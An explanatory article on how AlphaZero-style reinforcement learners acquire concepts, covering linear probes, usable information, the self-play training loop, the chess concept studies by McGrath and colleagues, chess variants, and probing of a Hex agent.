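# How reinforcement learners such as AlphaZero acquire new concepts from reward

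## What it means for a reward to give a network a new concept

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. In most current systems, the part that changes is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, with no human games to imitate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 world champion among chess programs, and lost none.

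Stockfish evaluated positions with hand-written features: material (the worth of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety, pawn structure, and possession of both bishops. AlphaZero's designers supplied none of these, and its only reward was the result of the game. Yet researchers who later examined the trained network could decode several of the same concepts from its internal states. Perhaps any system under enough pressure to win will develop the concepts that winning requires. Or perhaps chess provides unusually good feedback when a program learns it this way. Both explanations fit chess, but they lead to different predictions for tasks with worse feedback.

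### Concepts, probes and the information a network cannot add

A *concept* is a function of the situation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a rule that assigns a number to every board position. Its simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A harder one scores how freely each side's pieces can move. Such functions exist whether or not any machine computes them. A system has the concept when it can compute the function and use it on positions it has never encountered, which a memorised list of positions would not allow. A system's *ontology* is the whole set of concepts in which it represents its world.

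Anyone can read Stockfish's chess concepts in its source code. AlphaZero's lie somewhere in its *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network produces on the way from board to output. There are 16,384 of them after each of its 20 processing blocks. Researchers look for a concept there with a *probe*, a small model that they fit to the activations z in order to predict the concept c. For concepts that take a range of values, McGrath and colleagues used a linear probe,

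g(z) = w·z + b

and chose the weights w and the offset b to bring g(z) close to c on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They then scored the probe on 30,000 further positions. A score of r² = 1 means perfect prediction, and r² = 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average.

It is tempting to describe a high score by saying that the network has added information about the concept. It cannot have done so. A chess position and the rules together already settle whether a king is in check, and even who would win under perfect play. Information theory has a general theorem to this effect, the *data processing inequality*. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict, and t any computation on X alone. Then

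I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about Y. It can never create any.

What processing can change is how much of that information a limited reader can get out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an encrypted message. The ciphertext and the plain text contain the same information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could turn either into the other, but only the plain text is of use to an ordinary reader. To make the idea exact, they fix a set V of predictors that the reader may use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V can reach for Y given X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

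I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is restricted, the inequality fails, because decrypting the message raises I_V from about zero to a substantial value. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of noise, I_V equals r² times the variance of Y. So the chess probe's score, leaving aside the penalty on its weights, measures the information that a linear predictor can use. A low score does not show that information about Y is absent. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a great deal of information about Y and still give a linear predictor very little.

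On this account, training gives a network a concept by changing its weights until some layer represents a fact in a form that simple later stages can use. This helps AlphaZero itself as well as researchers with probes, because AlphaZero's outputs come from short final stages that read the last block and, like probes, can do only limited computation.

The same reasoning resolves a puzzle about the finished network. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe that the rules of chess and the AlphaZero algorithm are both short, so by classical measures the trained weights contain almost no information beyond them. They explain that classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a description of the algorithm is as good as its result. For anyone who would need thousands of processor-hours to run the algorithm, having the trained weights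 is very different from having only the description.

### Encoded, used and aimed at

A good probe score is evidence that a network *encodes* a concept, but it means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered significant information even from networks with random weights. McGrath and colleagues compared their results with the same probe on the raw board input and with the same probe trained to predict random numbers instead of the concept. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. One check is to train it on shuffled labels, where a high score suggests memorisation. Linear probes tend to pass this check and nonlinear ones tend to fail it, which is a reason to prefer linear probes.

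Recovering a concept with a probe does not show that the network *uses* it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues built training data where some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes sometimes recovered the property anyway. To show use, researchers can use an *intervention*, in which they alter the activations that seem to carry the concept and check whether the behaviour changes as it should if the network uses the concept. They can also use a *behavioural test*, a situation constructed so that the agent succeeds only if it acts on the concept.

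Interventions are also difficult, because editing the board to change one concept can alter others. If a queen stands between an enemy rook and its own king, no edit can make the queen safe from capture without also putting the king in check. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but McGrath and colleagues warn that it may push the network into states it never reaches in play, where its later computation stops making sense.

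A system can also encode a concept and use it constantly without aiming at it. Material is the clearest case in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the later journal version of the work, that AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish. A program whose aim was material would have kept the pieces. Material is a good predictor of who wins, so a network that predicts winners benefits from computing it, and from overruling it when other factors matter more. Finding out what a system aims at requires situations like these sacrifices, where the concept and the reward favor different moves.

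### How AlphaZero's training loop works

The network takes a position s and returns two outputs. The *policy* output p assigns a probability to each move, and the *value* output v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are noise at first. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor also started as a network with no knowledge of the game.

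The program then plays against itself. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which used 800 simulations in training. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. The second is a bonus that grows with the probability the network assigns to the move and shrinks with each visit, so that the search also explores promising moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the estimate to update the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program converts each move's visit count into a probability and selects its move from the resulting distribution, π.

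The training loop depends on the search's move probabilities, π, usually being better than the network's, p. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), the AlphaGo Zero paper, calls the search a "policy improvement operator". The network rated 3,055 Elo alone and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Search can improve even on a random network because it applies the rules of the game. When a simulation reaches checkmate, it receives the true result instead of the network's guess. The first reliable information therefore enters near the ends of games, and it can spread to earlier positions as the value output improves.

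When the game is over, the rules fix its result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program stores every position of the game together with its search probabilities and with z, taken from the side of whoever was to move. Gradient descent, a procedure that nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, then adjusts the network to lower the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

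The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The second term, the cross-entropy, multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the products, and takes the negative. It is smallest when p equals π. The third term discourages large weights. Here θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant.

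Suppose that in a position with three legal moves, the search gives π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the network gives p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and v = 0.2, and the player to move goes on to win. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is about 0.99, and it would fall to 0.80, its minimum for this π, if the network matched the search exactly. The formula has no terms for kings or pawns, so if the network forms a concept of king safety, it does so because the concept helps to lower one of these errors.

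The updated network then generates new games, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only after it won 55% of its games against the best network so far, while AlphaZero always uses its latest weights. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes the cycle as amplification, in which search turns the network into a stronger player, the network learns from that player's games, and the next search starts from a better network. In the paper's experiments with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, training went from random to perfect play on a 9×9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card.

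### Reward density and learnable signal

*Reward density* is how often the environment gives an informative reward. It is low in chess, where the only reward is the result at the end of a long game. But gradient descent depends on the *learnable signal*, which is feedback it can use to improve step by step, however often the reward itself arrives. A count of the training targets in one game shows how much the two can differ.

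Suppose White wins a game that lasts 80 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. The program receives one reward, but it stores 80 positions, each with a value target and a policy target, which makes 160 targets. The value target is +1 for the 40 positions with White to move and −1 for the 40 with Black to move. If each position has 30 legal moves, each policy target contains 29 independent numbers, or 2,320 over the game. The program ran 64,000 search simulations to produce them.

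The 80 value targets all restate one fact, the game's result, and some are misleading. If White stood badly until Black blundered on move 70, the earlier positions with White to move still carry a +1. Only averaging over many games corrects this. The policy targets are better because they differ from position to position and reflect what the search found there. Neighbouring positions are also very alike, so McGrath and colleagues drew an average of at most about 30 positions per game in their own training run. The original chess run drew more, roughly 65 training examples per game result, based on the 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions from 44 million games that Silver and colleagues report.

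The opponent also affects how much information a game provides, because a result is most informative when it is hard to predict. A player who wins half of its games gets one bit of information from each (ignoring draws), while a player who wins one game in a thousand gets about a hundredth of a bit. Self-play keeps the odds near even from the first random games to expert play, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as a natural curriculum.

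Some direct evidence indicates that the matching helps. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared ways of choosing opponents in a card game. One learning method scored 32.5% against a fixed scripted strategy called Smart after training against its current version, 28.8% after training against its earlier versions, and 29.9% after training against Smart alone. Training against an equal therefore prepared it better for Smart than training against Smart itself. The margins are small and come from one game, so they support the mechanism but don't show that it explains AlphaZero's success.

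*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that an agent trained by self-play may cycle through the same strategies and forget how to beat its former versions, although Silver and colleagues saw no such oscillation or forgetting in AlphaGo Zero. In chess, perfect play probably ends in a draw, so results between evenly matched players become less informative as both approach perfect play.

A network can receive plentiful feedback and still fail to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that all update at once, each by a fixed rule that depends on the cell and its two neighbours. The model had to predict the row after 48 updates from the starting row, and every example included the full correct answer. The rule numbered 15 produces a regular pattern, which the model learned quickly. Rule 54 produces complicated but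 partly predictable patterns, and the model learned much of their structure as its error slowly fell. Rule 30 produces rows that look like noise to a learner with limited computation, and the model learned no structure from them, even though the three rules are equally short and the supply of answers was the same. The same problem can occur in games. AlphaZero-style training fails on Nim, where the winning rule depends on parity (whether a count of ones is odd or even), although self-play labels every position in Nim as it does in chess.

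### Three readings of AlphaZero's success

On the *strong reading*, enough optimization pressure makes a system develop whatever concepts its goal needs. This reading would gain support if a needed concept appeared even where feedback was scarce or hard to learn from, and if failures disappeared when the same training ran longer or on a larger network. Jones's Hex results fit the strong reading but do not establish it. Strength rose smoothly with computing power up to perfect play, and each extra row of the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. However, training in Hex also supplies a search-derived target for every position, so the same curves would be expected if this learnable signal produced the improvement.

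On the *limited reading*, a system develops the concepts its goal needs only where training supplies learnable feedback for them. The cleanest test keeps the goal and the network fixed and changes the feedback. If a concept appears only when the training games contain situations that call for it, then pressure toward the goal was not sufficient to produce it. AlphaZero offers weaker evidence, in that its concepts are tied to the game it trained on. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that the same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. This would be expected if concepts come from a particular game's feedback, but a network could also fail to transfer simply because the boards and input formats differ.

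According to the *selection reading*, reward mostly strengthens and recombines concepts that the system already has. Researchers can check this by examining the system before reward training begins. If a probe or behavioural test already finds the concept, or if the system already solves the task once in many attempts, reward may only have made a rare behaviour common. AlphaZero started with little for reward to select. Its designers built in the rules, an input format shaped like the board, and counters for castling and repetition, but its weights were random and it had no earlier training. Language models are harder to judge because they train on enormous amounts of human text before reinforcement learning, so a concept that appears afterwards may already have been there.

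## Chess: which human concepts AlphaZero acquired, and when

AlphaZero's network began with random weights, so any chess concept it encodes at the end, beyond what the board itself displays, must come from training. To trace when these concepts appeared, McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, during a training run and probed each one for the same list of human concepts. Co-author Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, judged the program's play at different stages. They released a preprint in 2021 and a journal version in 2022.

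### How the probing worked

The run lasted one million training steps, each of which adjusted the weights on a batch of 4,096 positions from recent self-play. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without its tree search, so their results concern what it computes in a single pass from board to output. The 16,384 activations after each block amount to 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every block adds its own result to the activations it receives:

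z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z_d is the activations after block d, and f_d is the computation that the next block performs on them. Each block adds to the earlier activations instead of replacing them, so information about the board can reach late blocks even in an untrained network.

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, the version of the chess engine AlphaZero had beaten. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) explains that Stockfish's hand-written evaluation is a sum of sub-scores. Material adds up the value of the pieces, adjusted for where they stand. Imbalance gives a bonus for certain combinations, such as a pair of bishops. Mobility counts the safe squares to which pieces can move, space measures how much of the centre a side has secured, threats covers attacks on weak points, and king safety covers attacks on the king. McGrath and colleagues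 used the total and the sub-scores, and programmed 116 further concepts themselves. Several of those are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move is in check, can capture the enemy queen, or faces a threat of checkmate on the opponent's next move.

The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. AlphaZero never trained on human games, so the probes test whether the network computes a concept in positions from outside its own play, which is part of having the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because otherwise a probe for a rare event like a mate threat could score well by always predicting no.

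Suppose the question is whether block 10 encodes Stockfish's total score at step 64,000. The researchers ran each position through that checkpoint, recorded the activations z₁₀, and chose weights w and an offset b to minimise

average of (w·z₁₀ + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

where c is Stockfish's score for the position, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on them. The penalty is there because a probe with 16,384 weights and 100,000 examples has a lot of room to fit accidents of the sample. They then measured the probe's success on positions that they had held back:

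r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average score. If Stockfish's scores have a standard deviation of two pawns, always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 4. A probe that typically misses by about one pawn has a mean squared error of 1, and so r² = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts they fitted a logistic probe, which outputs a probability, and rescaled its accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. An accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8.

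They fitted a new probe for every combination of concept, block and checkpoint, then plotted each concept's scores as a surface over training time and network depth. They call these *what-when-where plots* because each shows what concept a probe can read, when in training it becomes readable, and in which blocks. Two of the controls form edges of the plot, with the raw board at depth zero and the untrained network at step zero. The third control, a probe for random labels, scored zero everywhere.

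A high probe score after training shows learning only to the extent that it exceeds the untrained network's score. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on 4×5 and 6×6 boards. In the 6×6 agent, probes could detect material advantage and mate threats before training began. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input forward, like those in AlphaZero.

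### What became readable

McGrath and colleagues could predict many of the concepts from the fully trained network's activations with high but imperfect accuracy. The probe for Stockfish's total score did best on block 10. For many concepts, probe accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, roughly 3% of the run, and then rose steeply. Within a trained network, accuracy usually rose through about the first ten blocks and then levelled off, so the network seems to finish computing most of these concepts in its first half. The later blocks may be used to select moves or to compute features that the researchers did not probe for.

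Mate threats were an exception, because the probe's score kept rising throughout the network. Detecting a mate threat requires considering the opponent's possible moves and seeing that one of them ends the game. McGrath and colleagues take the result as evidence that the network does some one-move look-ahead without any tree search. The probe shows that the activations contain information about mate threats, but not whether the network gets it by considering possible moves or by recognising typical mating patterns.

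The probe's mistakes gave a second hint that AlphaZero's network looks ahead. The researchers collected the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in the middle of an exchange of pieces. They suggest that Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured because Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to anticipate the recapture. Twelve positions are weak evidence for this explanation, but if it is right, the network's estimate of who is ahead departs from the human formula where AlphaZero's training requires a different estimate.

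Some concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations during training and then harder. Stockfish's threats score followed this pattern, becoming harder to read as the program grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, the material score became harder to read from the later blocks. Imbalance was readable in early blocks but not in the last one, from which the policy and value outputs are computed. The network may have replaced Stockfish's formulas with better measures of its own, or it may still hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot use, and the plots don't distinguish between these explanations.

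DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat these measurements on the same network. The nearest substitute is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project in which volunteers' computers generate the self-play games. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) probed 12 checkpoints of a Leela network with AlphaZero's architecture for eight concepts, and their results closely matched the original plots. The network first came to represent check strongly, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. Concepts about pawns showed up more strongly in the early blocks, which makes sense because a concept like doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file) is a simple pattern on the board. This replication rules out the possibility that the original results were peculiar to DeepMind's network,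 but it does not test a different way of learning, since Leela's networks also train on self-play guided by tree search.

### Which concepts moved the value output

A probe measures whether a concept can be read from the network, which is not very informative for material. AlphaZero's input has a separate 8×8 grid for each type and colour of piece, so adding up piece values is already close to a linear operation. A linear probe could therefore compute most of the material count from the raw board alone. But the untrained network lacks any connection between material and winning.

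To find out when that connection formed, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction of the analysis. They took a list of concept values c for each position and fitted a simple model to predict the network's own value output v:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, and AlphaZero applies the same function as the last step in computing its value output. The weights w measure how strongly the network's assessment varies with each concept. The researchers repeated this *value regression* at checkpoints throughout training, and on three separate runs that started from different random network weights.

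In the first version, the concepts were only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives a piece's value in pawns. If a pawn has a weight of 0.1 and a knight 0.3, a knight is worth about three pawns to the network. By 128,000 steps, an eighth of the way through training, these values had settled close to those human players use. Chess books commonly give 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

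The second version used six of Stockfish's sub-scores, scaled so that their weights were comparable. At the start, none of the weights differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from 32,000 steps on. Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps that soon disappeared, which is consistent with the finding that probes could not read it from the last block.

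Hammersborg and Strümke also saw their small-board agents learn material before king safety. They explain this order by how games are won as self-play progresses. Early on, both sides move almost at random, and most wins are accidents. The side with more pieces controls more squares and so has more chances to give checkmate by accident, which makes material a simple predictor of the result from the first games on. An exposed king is a serious weakness only against an opponent who can attack it, and self-play produces such opponents only after they have learned other things. On this account, agents learn concepts in the order in which the training games make them useful, as we would expect on the limited reading. The strong reading implies no particular order, so the result does not count against it either.

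McGrath and colleagues estimated AlphaZero's piece values by minimising absolute errors. According to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, they did so because squared errors gave piece weights that were systematically too low. If "too low" meant lower than the conventional values, then the choice of method produced part of the agreement with those values. The effect seems to be small, though. In the same paper's test of both methods on the neural network used by newer versions of Stockfish, squared errors gave only slightly lower values, still close to the textbook ones.

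### Opening moves and Kramnik's assessment

White has 20 legal first moves. For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's policy gave them roughly equal probabilities. Then, within a few tens of thousands of steps, it came to favour the two moves humans have played most, advancing the queen's pawn or the king's pawn two squares. The king's-pawn move went from one option among many to a fully accepted one in about 10,000 steps, 1% of the run. Black's replies to it changed just as fast. The combined probability of four standard replies, out of 20 possible, rose from 20% at the start to 80% by 60,000 steps.

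McGrath and colleagues note that this burst coincides with the rise in the concept plots. They suggest that the network could recognise good openings only once it had the right concepts, mainly material and mobility. This order is plausible because the first moves of a game win no material and their value lies in what they prepare. But the only evidence for it is that the two changes happened at the same time, and a general improvement in the value output could have produced both.

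AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, whereas human players' choices broadened over the centuries. The entropy of AlphaZero's first move fell from 4.32 bits, equivalent to 20 equally likely moves, to an average of 2.86 bits, or about seven moves. In recorded human games it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the human archive holds the games of fairly expert players while AlphaZero's record includes its beginner stage.

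Separate training runs of AlphaZero also settled on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main replies on the third move that experts consider equally good, a knight move known as the Berlin defence and a one-square pawn move. Two of four runs gave the knight move around 90% of the probability, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. This fits with concepts being learned from game results. If a network gives a rook the wrong value, it loses games and training corrects the error. Favouring one of two equally good moves brings no such correction, so chance early in the run can permanently determine which one it favours.

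Kramnik's assessment depends less on probes than any other part of the study. He examined games between checkpoints from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps before seeing the other results. Each checkpoint played 100 games against the next. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in every game. The 64,000-step version won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. The 128,000-step version won 52 games against the 64,000-step version and lost eight.

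In Kramnik's judgement, the earliest version valued material only crudely and lost games by entering exchanges that left it with fewer pieces. At 32,000 steps the program valued pieces well, but it underestimated attacks on its king and overestimated its own attacks. The 64,000-step version was better at evaluating both, and would sacrifice pieces for a lasting attack. By 128,000 steps the program could often identify attacks that would fail. It sometimes accepted the pieces that the 64,000-step version sacrificed, defended successfully, and won with the extra material.

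Kramnik reached this order by watching games, and it matches the value regression, where material came first and king safety later. His assessment has weaknesses as evidence, since he is one expert and a co-author, and nobody asked a second grandmaster to rate the same games. Skilled play also doesn't show that the network has encoded a concept, because AlphaZero normally chooses its moves with tree search, and in Hex the search finds a concept before the network encodes it.

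### Objections to the inference

The most obvious limitation is that people chose the concepts. A search for king safety and mobility can find those concepts, but it cannot reveal that most of the network is doing something else. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* calls this approach a bias that limits what researchers can discover. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and take the levelling-off after block 10 as a sign that their list covers mainly the earlier part of the network. As a first step beyond the list, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into recurring parts without needing predefined concepts. Some of the parts made sense to a chess player, but most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. The study therefore supports the claim that AlphaZero acquired many human concepts,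 but leaves open what share of its concepts are human ones.

A probe can also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with the concept. This is a particular risk for Stockfish's total score, because AlphaZero's network is trained to predict the winner, and Stockfish's total is a good predictor of the winner. A probe could therefore predict much of the total from the network's own estimate of the winner, even if the network never computed Stockfish's sum of sub-scores. The two measures do differ, however, in the exchange positions where a queen is about to be captured. The risk is smaller for sharply defined concepts. Whether the king is in check, for example, depends on exact lines between pieces, and it is hard to think of a rough substitute that would give the right answer nearly every time.

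Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows that training made the concept, or something close to it, easier for a probe to detect. It doesn't show which of the two the network holds. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in Hex, added a stricter check. It applied the same random rearrangement of cells to every board, which kept the pieces but destroyed their spatial relations, and retrained the probes on the scrambled boards. If a probe does much better on the real boards, its success must depend on how the network handles those relations. McGrath and colleagues did not report a test like this for chess.

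The largest gap is that probing cannot establish whether the network uses these concepts. McGrath and colleagues say that their methods reveal correlation, not causation. They defend this choice by arguing that a causal analysis would have required them to assume a diagram of which concepts influence which, and a wrong diagram would have misdescribed the network. The value regression partly fills the gap because it ties the concepts to an output that steers the search, but it still shows only correlation. If the network judged positions by some unknown feature that usually accompanies a safe king, king safety would still receive a positive weight. Establishing whether the network uses a concept requires intervening on the activations, as later studies of networks for Sokoban and chess did.

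Hammersborg and Strümke's smallest agent shows why it is risky to infer that a network has a concept just because good play seems to need it. The agent's 4×5 game is small enough for a computer to search completely, and it is a draw with best play. After training, the agent drew almost all its games against itself, which suggests to the researchers that it had found optimal play. Yet probes detected only a weak representation of check at every stage of training. This surprised the researchers, since a player in check has very few legal moves. Their best guess is that the concept was less useful on the small board, where the balance of legal to illegal moves is different. The 6×6 agent did develop the concept, as did AlphaZero. The small network may also have represented check in a way that linear probes miss.

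### What happens when the rules change

If AlphaZero's concepts come from the demands of the game, it should learn different concepts from a different game. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each with one small change to the rules. They wanted to help people design better versions of chess, and Kramnik, again a co-author, had publicly promoted one of the variants, chess without castling. The study is useful for the question of concepts because the learner stayed the same, with identical training settings and one million training steps for each of the ten versions.

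Afterwards the program played 10,000 fast games against itself under each set of rules. Tomašev and colleagues then estimated what the pieces were worth by fitting a model to the results:

g = tanh(w·d)

Here d contains the difference between the two sides' counts of each type of piece, together with a constant. The fit minimises the squared difference between g and the result of the game. As before, dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns.

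| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo: pawns may advance two squares at any time | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways: pawns may also move one square sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional ones, which gives some confidence in the method. The values change most in the variants that give pawns new powers. In Pawn-sideways, a queen is worth about six pawns instead of nine and a half. Most of the differences in the table come from the pawn, whose rules the researchers altered, since the queen's value measured in knights hardly changes. It is 3.1 knights in ordinary chess, 3.2 in Torpedo and 3.3 in Pawn-sideways.

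The model predicts the results of games and uses no data from inside a network, so it doesn't measure what the ten networks had learned. Stronger pawns win more games whoever is playing. The same calculation would probably give the pawn a higher value even if the data were thousands of Pawn-sideways games between two weak players. McGrath and colleagues' value regression used nearly the same formula but avoids this problem because it predicts the network's own output. Neither group reports applying that regression to the variants.

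The evidence that the programs themselves adapted comes from how they played. In Pawn-sideways games, AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, a trade that would be bad in ordinary chess but is fair given the piece values in this variant. Sideways pawn moves made up 11.4% of all its moves. In the variant where stalemate wins, 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues note that this figure is inflated, because the program often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate. Both endings earned the same reward, and the program showed no preference for checkmate.

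The policy outputs differed too. In Torpedo chess the network gave 66% of its probability to advancing the queen's pawn on the first move, against 38% in ordinary chess. The network for ordinary chess also strongly favoured the Berlin defence, in which White's main reply is to castle, while the network for chess without castling had no such favourite. Some of this last difference may come from chance in a single training run rather than from the rules, because McGrath and colleagues found that identical training runs disagreed on the Berlin defence.

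The variants make it unlikely that the traditional piece values are built into AlphaZero's design, since the same network and settings led to play that suited each new game. Whether its concepts follow the goal is harder to tell, because the goal barely changed. Only the stalemate variant altered which endings count as a win, and its piece values stayed fairly close to those of ordinary chess. In the other eight, the aim was still to checkmate the king, and the rules changed what helps to achieve it. AlphaZero's play adapted to those changes, but under each set of rules it had a million training steps of self-play, with a result and a set of search probabilities for every position. The variants therefore cannot distinguish a system that needs such feedback to adjust its concepts from one that adjusts them to whatever its goal requires.

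## Hex: search finds a concept before the network encodes it

The chess probes showed when concepts became readable in AlphaZero's network, but not whether the network learned them from the results of games or from the move probabilities that tree search produces. A study of the board game Hex gives better evidence because it tested the search, the policy output and the network's activations at the same points in training.

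In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of six-sided cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. Stones never move, and draws are impossible. Here is a small position with White to move, where B and W are stones and the other labels are empty cells:

```
a1  b1  B
  W   b2  c2
    a3  B   c3
```

Black's two stones don't touch each other, but both touch b2 and c2. This pattern is called a *bridge*. If White plays either cell, Black can play the other and complete a chain from top to bottom. If Black ignores White's move, White takes the other cell and wins with a chain from left to right. A player who has the concept can treat the two black stones as already connected without working through these moves.

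### Nine concepts and a stricter probe score

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Charles Lovering, Jessica Forde and colleagues examined 20 checkpoints of the best agent that Jones had trained on a 9×9 board. The agent searched 64 nodes per move and won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a hand-engineered program that can play perfectly on boards of this size. Its network is *fully connected*: every unit in the first layer takes input from every cell, so the architecture contains no information about which cells are neighbours.

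The researchers took nine concepts from human writing on Hex. Four are patterns inside the board that let a player connect even if the opponent interferes: the crescent, the trapezoid, the span and the bridge, which is the smallest. The fifth is a pattern that connects a stone to an edge. Two concern ladders, in which one player advances along an edge while the other blocks each step. The last two, dead cells and captured cells, are cells not worth playing in.

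For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards to train and evaluate linear probes. Boards with the concept contained its pattern plus random enemy stones. Boards without it had the same numbers of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered. Each concept came in two versions. In the short-term version, the pattern already reaches the edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, using it only helps to win later.

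They scored the probes by *selectivity*, a measure from research on language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a fixed random label that a probe could only memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence of what the language model encodes.

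According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity is evidence that a representation encodes the property, but low selectivity is inconclusive. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control is a poor stand-in for a task about language, because the best model for that control is a pure memoriser.

The Hex study used a different control, the randomly rearranged boards on which neighbouring cells are no longer neighbours:

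selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on scrambled boards

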